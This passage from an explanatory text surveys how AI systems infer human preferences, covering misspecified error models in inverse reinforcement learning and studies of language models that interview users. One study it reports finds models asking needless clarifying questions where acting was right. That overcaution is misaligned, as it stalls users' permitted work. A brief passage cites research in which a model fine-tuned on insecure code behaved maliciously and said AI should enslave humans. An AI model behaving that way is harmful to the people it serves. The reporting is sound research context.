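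### Wrong assumptions about the person

With the third hypothesis, the navigation system at least remained uncertain about the driver. Without it, every scenic trip would have made the system more confident in a conclusion that was wrong for the driver who had the roads mixed up. This problem is called *misspecification*. The designers built in a wrong assumption about how people choose, so the truth isn't among the hypotheses, and more data only makes the system more confident in a wrong answer. Steinhardt and Evans list three things about a person that an IRL system can easily get wrong: the actions available to her, the information she has and her long-term plans.

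If a system wrongly believes that someone could have done something, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to. For example, if a woman never takes the short route under a railway bridge because her van is too tall, the system might conclude that she dislikes something about that street. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A system could treat the blow as a choice that reveals the pilot's values, or as an involuntary movement like a sneeze. That depends on how software labels the actions in the video, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't correct the label because it never observes the pilot's mind.

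Mistakes about what a person knows or believes are probably more common. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences. If someone keeps forgetting his password, a system that doesn't allow for forgetting may conclude that he enjoys resetting it.

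When someone follows a long-term plan, a system can predict her behaviour well and still miss the purpose of it. Suppose a person spends 99 days on boring work in order to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that she likes boring work correctly predicts 99 days out of 100. A theory that correctly identifies her goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it might get two days wrong, making it less accurate than the first. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the first theory wrongly predicts that she will carry on with the boring work.

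Steinhardt and Evans also ran the inference on an imaginary procrastinator, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The model assumed that she chose the best option, apart from some random noise. On that assumption, someone who cares about the task should do it on the first day, because finishing earlier is slightly better. After six days of waiting, the model wrongly assigned a very high probability to the finished paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model, which allowed for procrastination, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

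The available records make plans harder to detect. Internet companies have far more short records of many different people than long records of any one person, and even the long records mostly cover what people do online. A long record might show a student reading course notes most evenings but leave out the exam she passes and the internship she gets because of it.

### Would unlimited data be enough?

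Better records would remove some of these problems. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a version with perfect records, which he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. A system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thinks even this problem remains wide open.

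Christiano argues that if a system only has to do a task as well as a human expert, it can copy her, and a more accurate model of her behaviour is always better. But a perfectly accurate model also copies her mistakes. To do better than she does, the system needs to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. It gets this from the error model, which describes how people fall short of what they want. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Engineers can't choose an error model by checking how well it predicts her behaviour, because several will predict it equally well but treat different parts of it as errors.

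Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. Perhaps he is in denial about the risks, or believes he would start again whatever happened. Either way, he may not value smoking. They conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would fail to find a person's true values even with data from infinitely many imaginary situations like this one.

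Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the narrowness of that task may explain why IRL worked as well as it did for Google Maps. He doubts that the same approach could work for designing a city or running a company. The exception also depends on drivers having roughly correct beliefs, so it doesn't cover the woman who has her two routes mixed up.

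People nevertheless work out what others want constantly, and they often agree. Anyone who sees a man sprint after a departing bus will conclude that he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it by a few seconds. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem also applies to human observers. People must therefore share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and people can't have derived all of them from observation.

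A machine would need similar assumptions from its designers. One is that people tend to move towards what they want, which rules out a smoker who always picks the worst option. Another is about what a person is likely to know. A commuter may misjudge the travel time on a road she never takes by ten minutes, but she probably knows where she works. The designers would also have to specify how much a person's wants change between situations. To find out whether Alice wants Bob or his money, a friend might watch how she plays when she knows his cards, but this helps only if she wants the same thing when she doesn't know them.

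The designers would also have to specify what counts as a mistake. For example, smoking a cigarette after promising to quit could be a lapse, while taking a detour to the coast on a sunny day is not. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that designers would need only a small set of assumptions and could learn the rest from data. But people disagree about what is a mistake. In research they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. So designers also have to decide whose judgement of mistakes the machine should follow.

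## Can a better model of human error repair the inference?

Psychologists have documented many of the ways people choose badly, so designers can write the best-known errors into the planner and apply Bayes' rule as before. The impossibility theorem still applies, because the designers are still supplying assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. But these assumptions can be more realistic than treating errors as random noise.

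### Writing known errors into the planner

Evans and colleagues did this for two errors, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. In standard models of discounting, each extra day of waiting takes the same proportion off a reward, so someone who prefers the larger and later of two rewards will go on preferring it as the dates approach. A hyperbolic discounter instead multiplies a reward that is *d* steps away by

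$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

where a larger *k* means more impatience. This number falls steeply at first and then levels off. Such a person would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 arrives she takes the $100.

In their main example, a woman sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same donut chain was closer to where she started, so this was an odd route for someone who only wanted a donut. Discounting can explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the café is worth 10 to her, a donut is worth 5, and *k* is 1. At the start, the café is seven blocks away and the nearer donut shop is four. The café is then worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the donut 5/5 = 1, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the second donut shop, the café is two blocks away and worth 10/3, or about 3.3, while the donut is worth 5, so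 she goes in.

Evans and colleagues call this woman *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A *sophisticated* agent is just as impatient but predicts it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

A system that assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise would count the visit as evidence that she prefers donuts, but one that modelled her as a naive discounter would infer that she prefers the café and could estimate by how much. If *k* is 1, she must value the café at least 1.6 times as much as a donut, because she set off for it, but less than 3 times as much, because she gave in. If the designers wrongly set *k* to 0.5, the system gets the wrong range, 1.5 to 2, but still infers that she prefers the café.

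To allow for false beliefs, the model also includes the person's estimate of how likely it is that, say, a noodle shop is open. Someone who takes a long route to the café and passes a closed noodle shop may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The system calculates the probability of each combination of wants, beliefs, impatience and noise.

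Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had twice gone straight to the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her later route. In another, people without this background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were the three the model ranked highest, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked ahead of temptation in both cases.

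In the last experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two of which ended at a donut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the judges said that she did. The match is weaker than it looks, because the first figure is a degree of confidence and the second is a share of people. With only 50 judges, 54% is also hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, about half the judges did not simply count visits, which is roughly what a model without hyperbolic discounting does. Agreement between the model and the judges doesn't prove that either is right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

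### Learning the errors from data

Designers can only build the human errors they know about into a model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because she wrongly expected the work to take two weeks. A system that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

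Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person will do. Training can adjust the network, the reward function or both until the predictions match the behaviour. To get around the impossibility theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then added one of two further assumptions:

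- **Some rewards are known.** The system learns the planner from tasks where it knows what the person wants, and then uses that planner to infer her rewards in other tasks.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The system first trains the network to plan well on simulated examples, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

In an interview with Shah, the podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that economists can come close to knowing exactly what someone wants in a task by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize.

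The researchers tested both versions in small grid worlds on twelve kinds of simulated people, including impatient, overconfident and short-sighted planners. They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function. The average was 89.5% for the version that had known rewards to learn from and 86.4% for the version that assumed near-optimality. It was 79.7% when they trained the same network to assume Boltzmann noise and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect choice.

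Learning the errors therefore helped, but a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the simulated people chose optimally, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a learned planner was much larger than the benefit of learning the errors. However, the exact algorithm recovered only 8.7% of the reward when the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational.

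Better networks would reduce the loss from clumsy planning. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is harder to fix. The simulated people were designed to plan this way, but a real person may be overconfident about deadlines and overcautious about money.

### Can mistakes be informative?

When the woman gave in to the donut, she revealed an upper limit on how much she valued the café. If she had walked straight to the café, a system that assumed she planned perfectly would have learned only that she preferred it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked in *Human irrationality* whether errors are often useful in this way.

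One study simulated people with eight kinds of error, because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward function to check inferences against. In small random environments with 64 equally likely reward functions, seven of the eight kinds could make behaviour more informative about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour, if the error had the right strength and the system modelled it correctly. The exception was a bias that included loss aversion.

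One of their simulations shows why. A driver has to merge into traffic, and there are four possible reward functions, so the system starts with two bits of uncertainty. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her rewards are, so her behaviour provides less than 0.01 bits of information about them. The behaviour of a driver who plans only three steps ahead provides about one bit, because she will swerve off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed and merge normally if she doesn't.

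Random noise in choices can help too. A perfect chooser takes the scenic road every time, whether she likes it slightly better or much better. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes it more often the more she likes it, so how often she takes it shows how strongly she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decisions a perfect chooser's behaviour contains no information about her rewards, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies them completely. The proof assumes her exact choice probabilities are known, and estimating them would require many observations.

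All of this depends on modelling the error. When a simulated person had a systematic bias and the system assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise, its inference could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away, and the system infers that the larger one isn't worth much to her. The system didn't need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right kind of error with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise, as in the café example when *k* was too low. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another worked better.

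### How far can a small modelling mistake distort the answer?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a system's model of a person has to be. Their first, discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Whatever data the system has, there could be a person who differs from its model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose reward function it gets badly wrong. But the proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Her quirks would have to fall on precisely the wheel angles the system recorded, which is very unlikely.

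Hong and colleagues' second result is that the expected error in the rewards is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person. This requires that only one reward function fits the data best and that the person's choices respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if she comes to prefer chocolate to vanilla as chocolate becomes more rewarding, making it even more rewarding must never switch her back. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this second condition, although many natural biases satisfied it.

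A proportional limit can still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues measure a model's error by how far its predictions diverge from the person's real choice probabilities. On this measure, a model that gives a 1% probability to something she always does scores about 4.6. If the designers assume a discount factor of 0.99 when hers is 0.98, with two available actions and rewards of at most 1, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 200.

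Their experiments are better evidence that small mistakes usually do little harm. In simulations with several biases, the error in the inferred rewards shrank as the model improved. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the system's model from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated these players, the system's estimate of the players' goal steadily improved. However, the system only had to infer the position of the landing pad, which is much easier than working out whether a smoker wants to smoke.

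Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and consider every possible reward function, and they reach a more pessimistic conclusion. The Boltzmann model can have the wrong *β* and still rank all policies correctly. This fits the earlier driving example, where a low *β* slowed learning but didn't change the conclusion. A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any error. None of the standard models is guaranteed to give the right answer if it is wrong about the discount factor or the effects of the person's actions.

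That paper counted any difference in the best policies or the ranking as a failure, whatever its size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a small mistake in the assumed model of behaviour isn't guaranteed to cause only a small error in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

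The reason is reward shaping. Suppose a system assumes that a driver's discount factor is 0.98. Her trips are consistent with a reward function that adds 1,000 when she turns on to the coast road and subtracts 1,020.4 when she leaves it one step later, because the two cancel out at 0.98. But if her real discount factor is 0.99, the later penalty counts for 1,010.2, so the reward function wrongly penalises the coast road by about 10. With a reward of 100,000 and a proportionally larger penalty, the error would be about 1,000. So however close the two discount factors are, some reward function that fits her trips is badly wrong.

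A sensible system would not choose this reward function when a simpler one fits just as well. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. Their scale also doesn't account for how strong a preference is. Suppose a driver takes the scenic road on 50.1% of days and the system estimates 49.9%. The system has reversed her ranking, which counts as the largest possible error, even though she hardly cares which road she takes.

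The two groups' theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, which rules out the alternatives that cause the trouble. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. It is more likely to hold for a navigation app that only has to learn weights for minutes, climbing and views than for an assistant that has to consider almost anything its user might want.

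### Changing how people answer

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, since this may help a robot learn more about what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a related attempt to get people to answer comparisons in the way the model assumes, instead of adjusting the model to fit people.

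The model of human error matters when raters can compare the same things by different rules. Suppose a rater compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car starts next to its destination, drives badly and arrives. In the other, it starts far away and drives well, but the clip ends before it arrives. A rater who judges what the car achieved will pick the first clip, while one who judges the driving will pick the second. If the system is built on the first rule but the rater uses the second, it may learn that arriving isn't worth much.

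The researchers tried three interventions. The first gave people the information they needed to apply the chosen rule. This requires already knowing the reward function, so it can only show what would happen under ideal conditions. The second trained people to follow the rule. The third changed the wording of the question. This also moved people's answers towards the rule, but the effect was statistically significant only for certain rules in certain settings.

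Rewording a question takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance. But the method is less relevant to chatbots, because most ratings of chatbot answers concern a single step, where the different rules largely coincide. It also only works on people who have agreed to give ratings, so it can't be applied to everyday behaviour such as the smoker lighting her evening cigarettes.

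### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can now predict people's choices without specifying what errors they make. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present a model of human behaviour based on the large language model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of human choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises how people interpret the model, but accepts that it predicts behaviour remarkably well on a set of tests.

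Researchers disagree about what those predictions show. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that Centaur would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that people didn't produce.

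For inferring preferences, Centaur's lack of a mechanism matters more than whether it counts as a theory. Bayes' rule requires a separate prediction of the person's behaviour for each candidate reward function. A model like Centaur makes a single prediction that already combines the person's wants and errors, so it can correctly predict that a smoker will smoke this evening without showing whether she enjoys smoking or is failing to quit.

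Experiments by Shah and colleagues show that a model can predict behaviour well without inferring the right rewards. Besides their two main methods, they tried training the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without assuming that people are close to optimal or that any rewards are known. Of all their methods, this one best predicted what the simulated people would do in new grid worlds, with an accuracy of 62% to 73%. But pursuing the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the available reward. The exact planning algorithm predicted only about 26% of an optimal person's moves but recovered 98.1% of the reward. One reason for its low accuracy is that several moves are often equally good, and the algorithm can't predict which one the person will pick.

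As Christiano's argument implies, an engineer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked one of the worst at inferring what people wanted.

Large datasets of choices could still help, because many psychology experiments pay participants for the points they earn, which gives researchers a fair idea of what the participants were trying to do. One of Shah and colleagues' methods requires tasks like these, where the rewards are known, and a model trained on them might learn how people fall short when they want points. To apply what it learned to the smoker, the model's designers would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes with cigarettes at home as participants make with points in a laboratory.

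## What does asking people add to watching them?

A driver takes the scenic road to work every morning, and her navigation app has three equally likely explanations. She may love scenery, she may love speed but wrongly think the scenic road is faster, or she may be afraid of motorways. Three equally likely possibilities amount to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. All three explanations predict that she will take the scenic road again tomorrow, so watching her do it removes none of this uncertainty. Asking her can remove it, because the explanations predict different answers:

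| Explanation | Tomorrow's trip | "Which road is faster?" | "Why do you go this way?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves scenery | Scenic road | "The motorway" | "I like the view" |
| Loves speed but is mistaken | Scenic road | "The scenic road" | "It's quicker" |
| Fears motorways | Scenic road | "The motorway" | "Motorways scare me" |

### Expected information gain

If the app asks which road is faster, there is a one in three chance that she says the scenic road, which would leave no uncertainty because only the mistaken driver would say that. There is a two in three chance that she says the motorway, which leaves two equally likely explanations, or one bit of uncertainty. On average 0.67 bits remain, so the question removes 0.92 of the original 1.58 bits. A truthful answer to "Why do you go this way?" removes all 1.58.

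Researchers call this average reduction the question's *expected information gain*. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*,

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(r) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,H(r \mid y, q)$$

Here *r* stands for an explanation of the person's behaviour, including her beliefs and her reward function. *H(r)* is the uncertainty before the question, *H(r | y, q)* is the uncertainty that would remain after answer *y*, and *P(y | q)* is how likely that answer is. A system can calculate the gain for every question it might ask and pick the question with the highest. A question with a predictable answer has zero gain, so there is no point in asking a commuter whether she wants to reach work.

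These figures assume that she answers truthfully and without error. If she instead names the wrong road 10% of the time, perhaps because she mishears the question, her answer to "Which road is faster?" removes only 0.48 bits, about half as much. People also misreport their preferences in ways that aren't random, and the questioner can influence what they say.

Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her answers too, because talking is also behaviour. Some planner would make her say "I like the view" no matter what she wanted. Questions help only if the designers assume that people mostly mean what they say. Observing behaviour can't confirm this assumption either, but it is often easier to accept than the alternative. For example, it is more plausible that a smoker means it when she tells her doctor she wants to quit than that she lights every cigarette because smoking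 is good for her.

The best question to ask depends on the decision, so it isn't always the one that yields the most information. If the app only has to decide whether to tell the driver about the motorway, "Which road is faster?" is enough. The advice would help only the mistaken driver, so the app doesn't need to distinguish between the other two explanations. That distinction would matter if the council opened a fast road that had no view and wasn't a motorway, because a driver who fears motorways would take it but one who loves scenery would not.

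The calculation also covers only explanations that somebody has thought of. Perhaps the driver goes past her mother's house every morning to check that the curtains are open. A system choosing questions to distinguish between scenery, speed and fear would have no reason to ask about her mother. But if it asks an open question, she can give an answer that nobody listed. This is an advantage over watching, where a missing explanation leads to misspecification.

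### How a language model asks

*Elicitation* means finding out people's preferences by asking them questions chosen for that purpose. An elicitation system starts with a prior over what the person might want. It picks a question, uses the answer to update the prior, and decides whether to ask another or stop. Many Bayesian systems can only ask people to choose between two options. Large language models have made it practical to ask almost anything, because they can write a question in ordinary words and interpret the reply.

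Much of the recent work starts from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers instructed GPT-4 to interview people. The steps were mostly implicit. The prior was whatever GPT-4 had learned in training. The researchers told it to ask informative questions but didn't calculate the information gain from any of them. To update this prior, they added each question and answer to the text GPT-4 read before making its predictions. They used a five-minute limit instead of a stopping rule.

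They tried three kinds of question: yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions, and invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article she might want to read. The 388 participants each used one method and then answered test questions, and GPT-4 tried to predict the answers. Some participants said which articles they would read, while others judged when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread or which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering these kinds of question, and in the articles task, others labelled real articles.

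Participants disagreed enough to make the questions worthwhile. The average uncertainty about a person's answer to a test question was 0.77 bits, about what you would get if 77% of people agreed. Asking questions improved GPT-4's predictions in all three tasks compared with no conversation, although in the email task only the invented examples gave a statistically significant gain. The evidence that interviews beat the written paragraph was weaker. They did better in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in every task, but the bread task had too few participants to establish a difference. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

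In the email task, the paragraphs participants wrote made predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". The concrete case reminded the participant of something the general description had left out.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could simulate the participants, which would make such experiments much cheaper. GPT-4, given invented biographies, imitated people well in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the one about the ethics of stealing bread. Several of the newer systems have nevertheless been tested only with simulated users.

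### Results with simulated users

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask questions instead of just instructing it to. They started with complete profiles of film viewers, which a language model had written from each viewer's ratings. A large model then wrote a question for each item in a profile, such as "Are there any specific directors whose movies you enjoy?", and the researchers deleted the items one at a time, most specific first, until the profile was empty. They trained a smaller model on the same steps in reverse, so that when given a partly empty profile, it would produce the question that would recover the next missing item. Reversing the steps put general items first, so the model learned to ask about genres before directors.

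In the test, the trained model asked a simulated viewer up to ten questions and rebuilt her profile from the replies. The researchers scored the rebuilt profile by how much its wording overlapped with the original. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two standard measures of overlap. Training taught the model to find what was in the profiles. But the simulated viewer replied "I don't know" to anything her profile left out, and a real viewer doesn't have a ready list of her tastes to answer from.

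Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, carry out each step of elicitation explicitly. Their system recommends investment portfolios. It adapts a method called OPEN from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), which also chooses questions by expected information gain but asks only for comparisons. GUIDE works as follows:

1. **Prior.** The system takes data from a survey of American investors and works out what people of a given age or with given holdings tend to want. It represents a new client by 200 possible sets of weights on things like risk and fees, each with a probability.
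2. **Choice of question.** It considers several kinds of question, including comparisons of two portfolios, questions about which of two goals matters more, and questions about firm rules. For each candidate, it calculates the expected reduction in uncertainty about how the client would rank the portfolios. Uncertainty about weights that wouldn't change the ranking doesn't count.
3. **Update.** Each set of weights becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted the answer. For comparisons, this uses the Bradley-Terry formula. When the client writes freely, a language model scores what the sentence implies about each preference, and the system treats the scores as evidence. The language model can also propose a preference that was missing from the list.
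4. **Stopping.** The system stops once its uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several turns.

The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, including a cautious retiree and someone who cared about sustainability. A language model turned each investor's hidden weights into conversational replies. The systems had 15 turns to find the best of 75 portfolios, and the researchers repeated this 50 times. They measured *regret*, how much worse the recommended portfolio was for the investor than the best one. After one turn, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, another Bayesian system. By the fifth turn, GUIDE's had fallen to 0.038, over 90% lower than either.

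Most of the early lead came from the survey and from looking for relevant preferences before asking detailed questions. A version of GUIDE that did both, but could ask only for comparisons, started at 0.279. Versions missing one or both started above 0.44. Asking other kinds of questions too helped somewhat over the next few turns. But for two of the investors, the full system's recommendations got worse after reaching their best, while the comparison-only version kept improving and finished ahead.

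The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL is somewhat unfair. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the researchers ran the two older systems on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model. The simulated investors also judged each portfolio by a weighted sum of its features, exactly as GUIDE assumes people do. Compared with language models used on their own, GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two investors and was competitive for the other three. Tiwari and colleagues say tests on people should come next.

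### Results with real people

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) used both kinds of user, so they can be compared. Its system, CLIPR, reads some examples of the requests it will face, asks about whatever the examples leave open, and writes a numbered list of rules. From one conversation it produced "Always serve drinks cold" and a rule against caffeine after lunch. It asks further questions only if its decisions start going wrong unexpectedly, and it accepts a new rule only if the rule wouldn't have made its past decisions worse.

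The researchers used simulated users to compare CLIPR with eight other methods on three sets of household tasks. In the kitchen tasks, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for Li and colleagues' interview method, which keeps the whole transcript instead of writing rules. A model shown the correct answers to some examples did about as well as CLIPR, at 82.8%. When a robot had to fetch objects, CLIPR scored 67.1% and the interview method scored 60.3%. When it had to tidy a house, CLIPR scored 47.8% and the interview method scored 33.8%.

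The researchers then recruited 30 people aged 18 to 30 and gave them 55 kitchen and everyday scenarios. Each participant tried three systems, and the two that interviewed people could ask up to five opening questions. The same scenarios had also been through a test with simulated users:

| Method | Familiar tasks, simulated users | Familiar tasks, real people | New kinds of task, simulated users | New kinds of task, real people |
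|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 94.6% | 84.0% | 97.6% | 87.3% |
| Interview transcript | 100.0% | 69.5% | 96.3% | 85.3% |

On familiar tasks, the interview method had a perfect score with simulated users, slightly better than CLIPR. With real people, it scored 14.5 percentage points lower than CLIPR. Some of the drop may come from the number of questions, since the interview method had 15 turns with the simulated users. But a developer relying on the simulation would have picked the wrong method for these tasks. On new kinds of task, the two methods didn't differ significantly with real people.

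Even the human study only partly tests whether the systems can discover what someone wants. Hyk and Saisubramanian kept the same set of preferences across the three systems, so that differences in accuracy would reflect how well each system represented those preferences. The results therefore provide less evidence about how well the systems would draw out preferences that a person had never put into words.

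A larger experiment, reported in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), combined watching and asking. Two options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. The experiment's system lists the differences that might matter, guesses what each choice implies, and displays its guesses in words. After someone picks one film over another, it might suggest that she likes emotional depth and isn't into action, and she can then correct it.

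About 900 people took part, half choosing between films and half judging which action in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. Each person made 20 choices. Some made choices and nothing more. Some could also keep or remove the system's guesses, and others could move each guess along a five-point scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The researchers then measured how much the corrections improved predictions of choices that the model hadn't seen:

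| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or removing guesses | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 (no reliable change) |
| Moving guesses along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Three of the four results show that using people's words along with their choices worked better than using their choices alone. The benefit was largest when the system had only a few choices to learn from, and it shrank as the number of choices grew.

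Participants also compared two summaries of their own preferences, only one of which used their corrections. They preferred the corrected summary in all four cases, including the one where the corrections hadn't improved predictions. So a person's agreement that a summary describes her well is weak evidence that a system can predict her choices. This also applies to CLIPR, whose rules 96.7% of participants endorsed as an accurate account of their preferences.

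### When should a system ask?

According to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), language models still rarely ask clarifying questions. But asking too often wastes the person's time. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to ask. If some action is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be, the system should take it without asking. If every possibility allows an acceptable action but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If nothing meets the requirements, more information about preferences won't help, so the system should propose relaxing a requirement.

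Suppose a group wants to rent a flat and hasn't said whether it cares more about light or quiet. If the same flat is best either way, the system doesn't need to ask. If one flat is brighter and another quieter, the system should ask which matters more. If every flat is over budget, it should tell the group and suggest a higher limit.

The researchers built 4,320 such problems, about flats, meetings, sharing out objects and matching pairs, and used exact algorithms to find the right response. In half of them, the right response was to act without a question or change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 came on problems where it should have acted. It failed on about 14% of those problems and on less than 1% of the problems that needed a question or change. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors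 on problems where acting was right.

However, the wording of the instructions made a large difference. In a further test, the researchers used pairs of closely matched problems, one where the model should act and one where it should not. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 76.7% of pairs, and in 98.3% when the researchers spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. Much of the unnecessary asking may therefore come from the prompt rather than from an inability to tell when a question matters. The contrast with everyday use may have a similar cause, since these instructions listed asking as an available response and most everyday requests don't mention it.

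No people took part in this study, and each problem came with a complete list of what the missing preference could be. A real assistant has no such list, so it has to work out which preferences are possible. For example, the group might reject the flat that is best for both light and quiet because one of them used to live there with an ex.

### What models learn about preferences from text

A system needs to know a fair amount about people to propose that someone might care about an ex. Language models have learned much of this from their training text, which contains many complaints, reviews, stories and explanations of why people did things. Earlier preference-learning systems started with a few features chosen by their designers.

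Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that she chose it for its small classes or its focus on liberal arts, not because it comes first in the alphabet. A standard reward model treats every difference that its representation can express as an equally plausible reason. But when the researchers asked a language model to explain choices in words, it reliably gave sensible reasons. They had the model explain many possible choices and then condense its explanations into ten themes, which they used as their list of what might matter.

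They tested the list of ten themes by itself on the participants who only made choices. Restricting a preference model to these themes improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with restricting it to ten random directions in the same data. Random directions are an easy baseline, but the themes also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most, which have no readable meaning. So knowledge from text helped a system learn from behaviour even when the person said nothing.

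Models don't automatically use this knowledge when engineers train them on examples. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations, even asserting that AI should enslave humans. A person who saw the same examples would be unlikely to conclude this. Putting the possible reasons for the examples into words before training can rule out such inferences.

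A model can also use the same knowledge to guess what someone wants on subjects she has never mentioned. The quality of these guesses depends on whether the model has learned about her or only about people like her.

### Predicting individuals from interviews

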